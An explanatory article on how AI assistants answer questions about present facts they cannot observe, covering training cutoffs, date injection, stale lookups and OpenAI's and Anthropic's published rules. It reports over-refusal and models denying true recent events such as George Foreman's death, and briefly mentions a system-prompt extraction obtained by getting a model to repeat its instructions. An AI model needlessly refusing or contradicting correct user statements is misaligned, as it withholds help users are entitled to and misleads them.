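# How an AI Assistant Should Answer Questions About Present Facts It Cannot Observe

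## What are live-state questions, and why can memory not settle them?

A live-state question is one whose right answer depends on the state of the world when it is asked. Examples are "What time is it?", "Who is the prime minister?" and "Is the pharmacy on my street open?" People ask such questions of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An assistant uses a language model to write its replies. The model has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. It cannot observe the present, so it receives a fact about the present only if a person or a program puts that fact into its input.

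An assistant can respond to a live-state question by declining to answer, giving an estimate (ideally with a range or a stated level of confidence), looking the answer up, or sending the user to a source that has it. If it declines too readily, it turns away questions it could have answered usefully, which is called over-refusal. Answering too readily from memory leads to stale answers, which were once correct but are now out of date.

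### What a language model has to go on

A model can draw on what it learned in training and on the text in front of it when it answers a question. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the first source parametric memory. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters (a very large set of numbers, also called weights) to improve its predictions. The model stores facts as a side effect, because a model that can finish a sentence about the discovery of penicillin has in practice stored who discovered it. "Memory" here always means parametric memory. Chat products also use the word for notes saved from earlier conversations, but the model reads those notes as text that the product inserts into the new conversation.

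A model's training data holds little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff, and in ordinary use its parameters do not change after training. *Limitations of Prompting*, a chapter of an Aalto University online course, gives the example of a model with a January 2025 cutoff and an election in March 2025. The model cannot reliably report the result from its training, and rewording the question does not help because it does not supply the missing result.

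The cutoff is also not a sharp boundary. Aalto University warns that a cutoff date does not guarantee complete or accurate knowledge of everything before it, and Anthropic publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Coverage of the last months before a cutoff is thin probably in part because people keep writing about events for years, so less text about those months exists by the cutoff.

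Some of this knowledge is already old when the model is released. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026. That model's memory was therefore at least two months behind on its first day, and the gap grows each day the model is in use.

Memory also mixes information from many different times. The training text spans decades, so "the current prime minister" refers to different people in different documents. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested whether a model's recall nonetheless points to a single year. It used 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, and worked out the years in which each answer would have been correct. If a model had a coherent sense of the current year, all its answers would agree on a year near the cutoff. Models fine-tuned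 on example answers declined 54% of the prompts and made up an answer to only 5%. When they did answer, the years still varied, though less than for models without that tuning. Even if the years had agreed perfectly, they would have placed the present at the cutoff, which is wrong for anyone asking later.

A model can also draw on its context, the text it can read while answering. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. In current Claude models, the context can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Anthropic estimates is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Besides the user's messages, it usually includes a system prompt, a block of instructions and facts that the developer provides before the conversation starts. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), one model's published system prompt, has a slot for the current date and time. It also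 includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026, after the cutoff of the model reading the prompt, and restored access on July 1. The notice adds that the situation may have changed since. A system prompt can therefore give a model information from after its cutoff, but that information can become outdated once the prompt is written.

A model may not use a fact even when it is supplied in the context. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignored supplied text that conflicted with what they had learned in training. This matters more for live-state questions than for most others, because supplied text and memory conflict when the world has changed since training.

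An assistant usually gets a present fact into its context by calling a tool, which is an outside function such as a web search, a clock or a price feed. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context for the model to use. That result is an observation that something else made at some earlier time, so it may be out of date. A help page from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, therefore overstates what its search tools do when it describes them as "effectively giving the models real-time awareness".

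A page fetched seconds ago can still be out of date. On June 22 The Washington Times (2026) reported that Keir Starmer had resigned and that Andy Burnham was poised to become prime minister. Burnham took office on July 20, as Schumacher reported for the broadcaster DW in *UK* (2026). An assistant that searched in August and got back only the June article would still identify Starmer as the outgoing prime minister. Some sources show when they were last updated. FlightAware's *Real-time Worldwide Flight Traffic*, for example, has a "Last updated at" line beside its live count of airborne flights.

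### Why the fact is out of sight

Four reasons explain most cases in which a model has not observed the answer to a live-state question. More than one can apply to the same question, and the remedies that can work depend on which ones apply.

**The fact may have changed since training.** The standard example is who holds an office. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a training cutoff of April 30, 2026, so its memory has Starmer as prime minister. A model with a June cutoff might have information about his resignation but not about his successor, Burnham. Because facts like this stay the same for months or years, the remembered answer is right on most days, but nothing inside the model changes when it becomes wrong. Burnham was the seventh British prime minister in ten years, so this answer goes out of date fairly often.

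**The fact changes by the minute.** Examples are the time and the price of a share. A more recent cutoff does not help, because even a model trained up to last night would not have the current price. Answers change at different speeds, and *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts them into twelve classes, from those that change within an hour to those that never do.

**The fact is local or private.** Anyone standing outside the pharmacy on the user's street may be able to see whether it is open, but perhaps nobody has written it down. The assistant may not even know the street's name. Research on outdated answers tends to leave such questions out. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), a study of old test questions, counts a question as time-sensitive only if it has a verifiable factual answer that can change over time, and it excludes questions that depend on personal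 or local context. The exclusion is sensible because the test needs one answer key for everybody, but results from such tests are weak evidence of how well an assistant handles questions like the one about the pharmacy.

**Nobody counts the quantity exactly.** Nobody records how many people are asleep at this moment, so a search can find only other people's estimates. The problem is milder for aircraft in the air, because tracking services count them, but each service counts only what its own system can detect and classify. Airways (2026) reported that Flightradar24 logged 287,364 flights on July 23, 2026, and classed 153,359 of them as commercial. The total includes gliders, drones and some military flights. Airways cautioned that the commercial figure was a tracking record and did not cover every flight in the world.

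### Forgotten facts and future facts

Models also lack good answers to two other kinds of question, which call for different treatment. The first kind asks about a settled fact that the model has failed to retain. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of how to measure models' confidence, used another model to remove time-sensitive questions from a test set. The instructions for that model list who wrote *1984* and who discovered penicillin as settled, and the prime minister of Japan, the population of India and the latest version of Android as time-sensitive. A model can fail on either type, since Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones.

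Even a model with perfect recall of everything written before its cutoff could be wrong about who the prime minister is now, though it would never miss a question about penicillin or an obscure medieval treaty. Better training can fix forgetting, but it cannot supply an observation that nobody had made when training ended.

Two of the time-sensitive examples in *Shared Doubt* depend less on the present than they seem to. The assistant needs only today's date to identify "last year's" Champions League winner, provided the final took place before the cutoff. It can calculate the age of the president of France from today's date and a date of birth, assuming the same person still holds the office.

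Live-state questions also differ from questions about the future. Looking up who will be prime minister in 2030 can produce only forecasts. A live-state question already has an answer, and the user could often find it at once by looking or by checking a nearby instrument. An assistant that declines to answer one can therefore nearly always suggest where to check.

### Four examples and three responses

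Three terms come up constantly in work on these responses.

Abstaining means withholding a definite answer, for instance by saying "I don't know." According to Aalto University, abstaining can avoid an unsupported claim, but deciding when to abstain remains difficult in practice.

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If it gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence each, about eighty are correct.

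A Fermi estimate is a rough figure for an unknown quantity, built from factors that are easier to estimate. To estimate how many people are asleep now, one could multiply each time zone's population by the share of people who sleep at that local hour, then add up the results.

The table gives an example of each response to questions about the time, the British prime minister, the number of aircraft in the air and the pharmacy. The estimate for the prime minister assumes a model with an April 2026 cutoff and no search result.

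| Question | Declining | Estimating | Looking up, or sending the user to a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time is it? | "I have no clock to read." | "This conversation began at 2:10 p.m., so perhaps about half past two." | Call a clock tool, or point to the user's phone. |
| Who is the UK prime minister? | "I can't tell who holds the office today." | "Keir Starmer, as of April 2026. That may have changed." | A search finds that Andy Burnham took office on July 20, 2026. |
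| How many aircraft are in the air? | "I have no live count." | "Roughly 10,000 to 24,000, depending on the hour." | Read a live counter and give the time of its last update. |
| Is the pharmacy on my street open? | "I can't see your street." | "On a weekday afternoon, probably. On a public holiday, less likely." | Check the posted hours, or suggest a phone call. |

An assistant can usefully estimate the current time only if the context contains a timestamp. Without one, its guess is close to worthless, and the user can nearly always check a clock. Declining to guess does little harm as long as the assistant suggests doing so.

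An assistant can't answer the prime minister question with a range, because a name is either right or wrong. The closest it can come to an estimate is to give the last answer it knows, along with the date of that information. If it says only "Keir Starmer", the user can't judge whether the answer is likely to be out of date.

Memory does best on the number of aircraft in the air, because the exact count changes every minute but its range changes slowly. *How Many Planes Are in the Sky Right Now?* (De Vries, 2026) put the count at roughly 10,000 to 24,000, depending on the hour. *Flightradar24 registered a record number of planes in the air* (Mezha.Media, 2023) reported a record of more than 22,000 at once, which still falls within that range. A model that had seen only the older figure could give a useful answer today. It could also be badly wrong if it instead recalled the 287,364 flights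 that Flightradar24 logged over a whole day, which is about twelve times the top of the range for a single moment.

Even looking up the pharmacy's hours may not settle whether it is open now. Posted hours record when the owner planned to open, and a holiday or a staff illness can make them wrong. The assistant can use them only if it knows which pharmacy the user means and what time it is there. A good reply might give the hours, mention that they are only the posted ones, and add the phone number for a user about to make a special trip.

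## How can an assistant tell what the date is and how old its knowledge is?

A language model has no clock. It does not run between messages, so a pause of ten seconds and a pause of three weeks produce the same input unless the software adds the elapsed time to the context. An assistant therefore has to read the date somewhere or infer it. To judge how old its knowledge is, it also needs to know its training cutoff, which models often get wrong.

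### How the date and time reach a model

Chat products usually put the date in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that Claude's website and mobile apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply when a developer calls the model directly from another program, so the developer has to add the date. The date can also be wrong if a user reopens a chat after a week and the software has not updated it.

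Many open models, whose parameters anyone can download, come with a chat template, which is code that formats the conversation before the model reads it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always taken from the host computer's clock. The IBM and Mistral templates insert it only if the developer has not written a system prompt, so a developer who adds one for another purpose may remove the date without noticing.

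The date line also affects answers that have nothing to do with the date. Zahran and colleagues ran six models on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following, and changed only the date. Changing from one plausible date to another switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Most of the switches cancelled out, so total scores moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. Changing how many questions the computer handled at once had about the same effect as moving the date by a day. Testers should therefore record the date they used, but these effects are hardly a reason to leave out the date line.

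An assistant can also call a clock tool, which gives the time at the moment of the call. A web search is a poor substitute, because a search engine may return a stored copy of a page, and many time sites display the time using code that runs only in a browser.

In November 2025 Elissa Welle of The Verge, a technology news site, asked ChatGPT for the time and got right answers, wrong answers and refusals. *Why Can't ChatGPT Tell Time?* (2025), Slashdot's summary of her article, explains that OpenAI can give ChatGPT access to a system clock, and does so through features such as Search, but every check takes up space in the context. A timestamp takes perhaps 20 tokens, so stamping each of a thousand messages would use only about 2% of a million-token context, but a larger share of a shorter one. Sending a photograph of a clock may not help, since Pasquale Minervini, a researcher at the University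 of Edinburgh, said that leading models struggle to read clock faces.

Measuring a duration requires reading the clock at the start and again at the end. Gizmodo reported that when people asked ChatGPT how long a conversation had lasted, it gave durations that seemed made up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT's voice model could not run a timer and that it might take "another year before something like that works well".

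### Why the stated cutoff can mislead

An assistant needs both today's date and its knowledge cutoff to work out how old its knowledge is. Some developers supply both. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, puts the date directly below the cutoff. Other developers don't publish a cutoff. *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of whether AI agents notice that facts have changed, lists reported cutoffs for recent models ranging from December 2024 to January 2026, but several are missing.

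A model's stated cutoff is the date its training data ends, which can be much later than the period the model recalls best. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) called the best-recalled date the effective cutoff and measured it separately for each source of text. For Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicted the text, on every version. The effective cutoff was the month with the lowest perplexity.

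For the RedPajama model, that month fell in mid-2019, although its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found two causes. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its new releases contain many old pages. The software that removes duplicates also missed copies that differed slightly, which left many outdated versions of the same article in the data. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from versions older than 2023. Models trained on a collection called the Pile did much better, because the Pile's makers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times.

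Old text affects answers as well as predictions. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) wrote 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched those for 2019 best. Fine-tuning it on questions with 2022 answers raised its score for that year by up to 62%, even though those questions did not mention a date. The researchers chose training examples that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so much of the gain probably came from getting it to recall newer facts that it had stored but seldom used.

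These models are old now, but newer ones show similar gaps. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in their scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for events after February 2023, then to 0.05 for events after December 2024. The second drop fits the model's stated cutoff of January 2025. The first suggests patchier knowledge of the two years before that cutoff, although the model also declined more of those questions (47%, up from 29%), so some of the drop may reflect caution.

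The measured cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. Meta gives Llama 3.3 a cutoff of December 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues found its last drop in September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on monthly American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. It did no better than chance on data from after mid-2021, though its answers still indicated knowledge of figures up to early 2023. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the measured limit matched the stated cutoff of September 2024.

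A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. The researchers could not rule out a guess, because newspapers had discussed the planned meeting in October. The release date is the firm limit, since a model's parameters seldom change after that.

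### What models answer when asked

Models tend to give a cutoff that is too early. Pęzik and colleagues list the cutoff each model gave beside the one its developer published. Of the 22 models with a single published cutoff, 16 gave an earlier date and six matched it. The median shortfall was nine months. Thin coverage of the final months in the training data probably explains part of this. Text about older chatbots is another likely cause. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which was almost three years too early but was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

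The year a model gives as the current one depends heavily on fine-tuning. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested a small open model, OLMo2-1B, before and after fine-tuning. The model's answer at first varied widely with the wording of the question, but after fine-tuning it was always 2023, the most common year in the tuning examples. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those examples, the model answered 2223. A model with no date in its context is therefore likely to repeat a year from its training examples.

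A line giving the year corrects a model's answer about the date more reliably than it corrects the rest of what the model writes. The same study had models continue phrases such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next verb was past, present or future. After fine-tuning on prompts that stated a year, OLMo2-1B repeated the year it was given in 94.6% of trials, but its verb tenses switched at the right year in only 1.7%. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, always repeated the year and got the tenses right 53% of the time. The years ran from 1900 to 2250, which is a harder test than a date a few months after the cutoff. The result still suggests that an assistant could give today's date correctly and then describe a finished tournament as upcoming.

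Qian and colleagues found a similar split when they told GPT-5 to assume a past date and predict a figure published soon afterwards. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the figure fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The assumed date changed how the model described its knowledge but did not remove that knowledge. Likewise, telling a model today's date does not give it any news from after its training cutoff.

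### Estimating the date without a clock

Suppose that an assistant has a stated cutoff but no date, no tools and no clues in the conversation. The time since its cutoff has two parts:

time since cutoff = (release date − cutoff) + (today − release date)

The time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release varies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, two and a half months after its stated cutoff, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about six months after its stated cutoff. For the 22 older models in Pęzik and colleagues' list, the gap ranged from one to 14 months, with a median of seven and a half. Paleka and colleagues found that the gap was shrinking. For a recent model, it is reasonable to assume a gap of two to eight months, with any length in that range equally likely.

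The second part is the time between the model's release and the question. If a question is equally likely to come at any point in the first year after release, this part runs from zero to 12 months. The first part averages five months and the second averages six, so the best guess is that 11 months have passed since the cutoff. Combining the two spreads gives a 90% interval of about five to 17 months. For Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff at the end of January 2026, the best guess would be the end of December 2026, with a range from late June 2026 to early July 2027.

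The assumption that a model stays in service for a year is the weaker one, because some products keep older models much longer. In January 2026, a ChatGPT version with a cutoff of September 2024 was still in use and produced an answer denying the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That 16-month gap is near the top of the range.

The same assumptions show why "it is still my cutoff year" is usually a poor guess:

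| Stated cutoff | Chance it is still that year | Chance it is the next year | Chance it is the year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| End of June | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| End of September | 1% | 82% | 17% |

Even with a January cutoff, the guess is right no more than half the time. An assistant that has to rely on its own impression of its cutoff should guess an even later date. Adding the median shortfall of nine months would put the best guess roughly 20 months after the cutoff it would name.

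Clues in the conversation can narrow the range of possible dates. If the user pastes in a receipt dated October 3, 2026, today is no earlier than that, unless the date is a misprint, and probably not much later, because people mostly ask about recent documents. The travel date on a flight booking is weaker evidence because it may be in the future.

### When models deny true dates and events

An assistant that assumes that the present date is its training cutoff may reject a correct statement about something more recent. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of an assistant that was asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replied that he "is still alive as of 2025". Foreman died on March 21, 2025.

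Earlier Claude models would deny that Donald Trump was president. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) attributes this to the models' knowledge cutoff combined with what they had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. A true statement about the 2024 result resembled a false claim that the training data had often corrected. Anthropic added a sentence to the system prompt saying that Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025, then removed it for Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

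Google's Gemini 3 reportedly made a similar mistake about the date itself in November 2025, when it rejected AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* cites Karpathy in a passage on models that refuse too often because they misjudge their cutoff.

In these cases a model treats a gap in its memory as evidence that something did not happen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows when that is reasonable:

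odds after = odds before × P(no memory if it happened) ÷ P(no memory if it did not happen)

If a president had taken office three years before the cutoff, the training data would almost certainly mention it, so the fraction is close to zero and the missing memory is strong evidence against the claim. If the claimed event falls after the cutoff, the assistant would have no memory of it whether or not it happened, so the fraction is one and the odds should stay where they were. For the last months before the cutoff, the fraction is in between, because the training data contains less about them.

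A model can reason this way only if it knows roughly what its cutoff and today's date are. It can then infer that an inauguration has taken place since the cutoff, but not who took office. The sentence Anthropic added gave the name.

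## What do developers tell their assistants to do?

A developer can put a single fact into a system prompt, as Anthropic did with the president's name, but it can't list everything that might change. So OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general rules for answering when a model's knowledge may be out of date. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it uses in training them. Anthropic's are in the system prompts for its Claude apps.

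### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

In the "Express uncertainty" section of its October 27, 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant, as a rule of thumb, to mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. A warning matters more when the assistant is less sure and when a wrong answer could do more harm. An out-of-date answer could do much more harm to someone about to cross town to a pharmacy for urgent medicine than to someone who wants the prime minister's name for a pub quiz.

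OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty. One is outdated information, "due to the model's knowledge cutoff or rapidly changing circumstances", which covers the questions about the prime minister and the time. The pharmacy question fits better under facts that can't be determined from the assistant's position, such as private information, and under doubt about what the user means. The remaining two causes are gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, and predictions about the future.

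OpenAI then ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedged answer comes with a warning that it may be wrong. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that the assistant should use reasoning and tools to become more certain where it can. An assistant doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be right, so it can't use the ranking alone to decide whether to answer.

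Some answers to live-state questions are also hard to place in the ranking. Suppose that in August 2026 an assistant gives the prime minister as "Keir Starmer, as of April 2026, though that may have changed". That statement is true, but a user who wanted today's prime minister still has the wrong name. The answer ranks above saying nothing if it counts as a hedged right answer, but below if it counts as a hedged wrong one.

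OpenAI's worked examples are more definite. Two of them ask for an MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a program computes from a piece of text and that nobody could guess. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may remember it. OpenAI approves of a reply that gives it without a hedge, and finds "minor issues" with one that gives the same hash after "If I remember correctly". For the word "gremlin", whose hash the model has not memorized, the approved reply recommends a dedicated tool. A wrong hash breaks the rules even after "I believe", although OpenAI considers it worse without those words. Guessing the time without a timestamp in the context is much like guessing the hash of "gremlin", and a hedge doesn't make the guess useful.

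The assistant can also break the rules by giving up too soon. In another example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejects both a confident guess that the pill is ibuprofen and the reply "I can't answer that". In the approved reply, the assistant says the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. For the pharmacy question, an assistant could likewise ask for the pharmacy's name, which the user probably knows, and then look up its hours.

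By default, OpenAI wants the assistant to express uncertainty in conversational language, such as "I think" or "If my information is up to date". It should avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them. The guidance cites no evidence that users understand words better than numbers.

The rule is looser for an answer that is itself an uncertain quantity. The assistant should use round numbers and words such as "about", and it can give a range. In OpenAI's example, the assistant can give the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age as "over 100" or "100-150", but not as "127". "Roughly 10,000 to 24,000" would therefore be an acceptable answer to the question about aircraft in the air. Adding "and I'm 90% sure of that range" would go against the default unless someone had asked for it.

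These rules are guidelines, the lowest level of authority in OpenAI's Spec. Users and developers can override a guideline without mentioning it if the context makes clear that they want something else. The developer of a flight-tracking app could also instruct the assistant to give a 90% interval with every count.

### Do the Paraguay and Giants examples fit together?

Two examples in the same version of the Spec seem to treat old information differently. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved reply, the assistant searches the web and gives an estimate of "approximately 6,972,807" as of January 8, 2025. OpenAI rejects a reply that the population "is currently 6,109,644", according to the 2022 census, because the model's knowledge is probably out of date.

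In the other, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", which could mean any of several sports teams. OpenAI accepts a reply that asks which team the user means. It also accepts a list beginning "As of August 2023" if the assistant's saved notes show that the user is a fan of the San Francisco Giants. The same list without those notes is a violation because the assistant guessed the team. The list's age does not affect the verdict, although the list was more than two years old when OpenAI published that version and baseball teams change their players many times a year.

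The examples are easiest to reconcile by their wording. "Currently" presents an old figure as today's, while "As of August 2023" shows how old the list is. The rejected Paraguay reply mentions the census year but still describes the figure as current. On this reading, an assistant can give an old answer if it dates the answer correctly.

That doesn't explain why the Paraguay reply uses search and the roster reply does not. In the same section as the Giants example, OpenAI tells the assistant to fill gaps with context or trusted outside sources, including web browsing, before asking the user. An assistant that could search should therefore have looked up the roster too. The dated list makes sense as a fallback for an assistant without search, but OpenAI doesn't label it as one. The example is meant to teach how to handle ambiguous questions, but a model trained on it could also learn that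 it doesn't need to search if it dates its answer.

The Paraguay example has its own problems. The approved figure is 14% higher than the rejected one. A country's population hardly ever grows that much in two or three years, so most of the difference must come from the sources, a census and an estimate based on United Nations data. Searching changed the method of counting as well as the date, and a newer date doesn't make the second method more accurate. The approved reply also gives an estimate to the last person, even though OpenAI advises using round numbers. A better reply would be that Paraguay has about 6.1 million people according to its 2022 census, or about 7 million according to a more recent estimate.

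### The October 2026 revision, and whether models follow the Spec

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The revision is organized around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

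*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the October revision also removed most of the Spec's style rules. The default against percentages is partly a style rule, so it is more likely to have been removed than the principle that a model should admit uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". A reversal on uncertainty is therefore unlikely, but the revision may not have kept the ranking or all of the examples.

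KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on using context, which includes earlier conversations, saved notes, files and tool results. Under this section, the model should weigh the usefulness of such information against several risks, including that it is out of date. If an assistant has a saved note from last winter that the user's pharmacy closes at six, it should not repeat that as today's closing time just because the note is there.

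OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 rules. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o (released in 2024), 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

These figures provide little evidence about how models answer live-state questions. The test has fewer than three conversations per rule on average, and Guo and Wolfe break the results down only by the Spec's main sections. They also list tool use as something still to add, so the test can't show how often a model would search for Paraguay's population before answering. The model that did the grading also got the highest score, which could partly reflect a preference for answers like its own. Guo and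 Wolfe checked the grading instructions against human judgments, but they caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Their results suggest that newer OpenAI models follow the Spec as a whole better than GPT-4o did, but don't include a compliance rate for the rules on uncertainty.

### Anthropic's cutoff rule

Anthropic's published prompts address outdated knowledge more directly. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, Anthropic gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of January 2026 and tells Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in January 2026 would" if talking to someone from the current date, which the software fills in.

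If asked in November 2026 for the British prime minister, someone who had followed the news closely until the end of January and heard none since would name Keir Starmer and mention that their information was ten months old. They would know that the men's football World Cup had taken place over the summer, but not who had won. If asked how many aircraft were in the air, they could give the usual range without apology.

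Anthropic also gives Claude instructions for particular cases. When asked about current office-holders, Claude should give the latest information it has, say that it may be outdated, and direct the user to web search, which users can turn on or off. It should tell users when it can't know whether something happened after its cutoff. It should mention the cutoff only when it is relevant, so it should answer a question about penicillin without mentioning it.

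Claude is instructed neither to agree nor to disagree when a user mentions an event after its cutoff, because it can't check the claim without search. This guards against mistakes like that of an assistant that insisted George Foreman was still alive. Taken literally, however, the instruction makes Claude more cautious than a well-informed person would be. If a user mentioned that the United States had held midterm elections in November 2026, such a person would agree, since the date was fixed long in advance. They would doubt a claim that the country had abolished its Senate in March. Claude can't settle either claim from memory, but the first is far more likely to be true.

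Anthropic handles some changing facts in other ways. In Opus 4.7's prompt, it instructs Claude to tell users who ask about message limits or Claude's price that it doesn't know, and to give them the address of Anthropic's support site. The correct price is available there, so this is more useful than giving last year's price with a warning, as the cutoff rule would suggest. For eating disorders, Anthropic names a helpline to recommend and warns that another organization's line has permanently closed. An outdated answer could give someone in distress a number that no longer works, and a general warning about the cutoff would help them less than the right number.

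The notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about the two suspended models is a similar correction. It includes a warning that the situation may have changed. Without it, Claude would have little reason to doubt a statement in its own instructions.

### Checking for a tool before declining

Apart from the dates, the cutoff rule is almost identical in the February 2026 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger change between that prompt and Opus 4.7's is in the instructions about tools. An assistant can have access to more tools than its context lists at the start, and a function called tool_search lets it look for the others. Anthropic tells Opus 4.7 to call that function before concluding that it can't access something, such as the user's location or calendar. According to the prompt, "I don't have access to X" is correct only after the search finds no suitable tool.

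This changes which answers are honest. The modest answer "I have no clock to read" is false if a clock tool was available and the assistant never looked for it. The same goes for "I can't see your street" if the assistant could have found the user's location and the opening hours of nearby pharmacies.

Anthropic also tells Opus 4.7 to use a suitable tool before asking the user for missing information, and to search again if the first results are off target. It prefers this to having users look it up themselves. Sonnet 4.6's prompt has neither instruction, so, read strictly, it allowed that model to send a user to a source the model could have checked itself.

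Anthropic does not publish the additional instructions that Claude receives when web search is on. An unofficial extraction from April 2026 contains a rule to search before answering any factual question about the present day. People usually obtain such text by getting a model to repeat its instructions, so the wording may not be exact. If the extraction is broadly right, Claude would look up the prime minister every time it was asked with search on, and the published cutoff rule mainly describes what it does with search off.

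### How the two developers' rules compare

The table applies the October 2025 Model Spec and Opus 4.7's published prompt to the four example questions. Neither developer discusses these exact questions, so the entries are interpretations.

| Question | Following OpenAI's rules | Following Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| What time is it? | Use a clock tool, or recommend a clock. Don't guess without evidence. | Look for a clock tool before claiming not to have one. |
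| Who is the UK prime minister? | Search. Failing that, name the last known one and make the doubt clear, or don't answer. | Search if possible. Failing that, name the last known one, warn that this may be outdated and point to search. |
| How many aircraft are in the air? | Search, or give a round number or a range, normally with no percentage. | Search, or give the range that a well-informed person would. |
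| Is the pharmacy on my street open? | Use any available context or tool, then ask which pharmacy if that is still unclear. | Look for a tool that gives the user's location before asking. |

Both developers want an assistant to look facts up first and not to present old information as current. Both also discourage refusals that a little more effort would have avoided. They differ most clearly on what to do when a lookup is impossible and the remembered answer may be wrong. Anthropic tells Claude to give the last known office-holder with a warning. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one, which favors not answering if a change is likely, although in its Giants example it accepts a dated list of players.

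They also differ on how to express confidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a separate document about the model's values and character, asks it to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. Calibration rules out needless hedging as well as overconfidence. If Claude warned every time that an answer was "quite possibly outdated", and 99 in 100 of those answers were still correct, the warning would be badly calibrated. OpenAI similarly marks down a hedge on the hash of "hello". But its default against percentages makes calibration harder to check, because people must decide what success rate "I think" stands for before they can compare it with the actual rate. The Opus 4.7 prompt has no such default, so Claude can give a percentage without the user asking for one.

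The rules also cover different products. OpenAI trains its models on the Spec, so it should also shape other companies' products that use those models, unless a developer overrides it. Anthropic's prompts apply only in its own apps. A company that builds a travel assistant on Claude gets the habits Claude learned in training, but has to write any cutoff rule itself.

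## How should the choice between declining, estimating and looking up be made?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its assistant what minimum probability of being right makes a remembered answer worth giving. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to work this out. For each response, the method is to score every possible outcome, multiply each score by the chance of that outcome, and add up the results. The total is the response's expected value, and the assistant should choose the response with the highest one.

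### When answering beats declining

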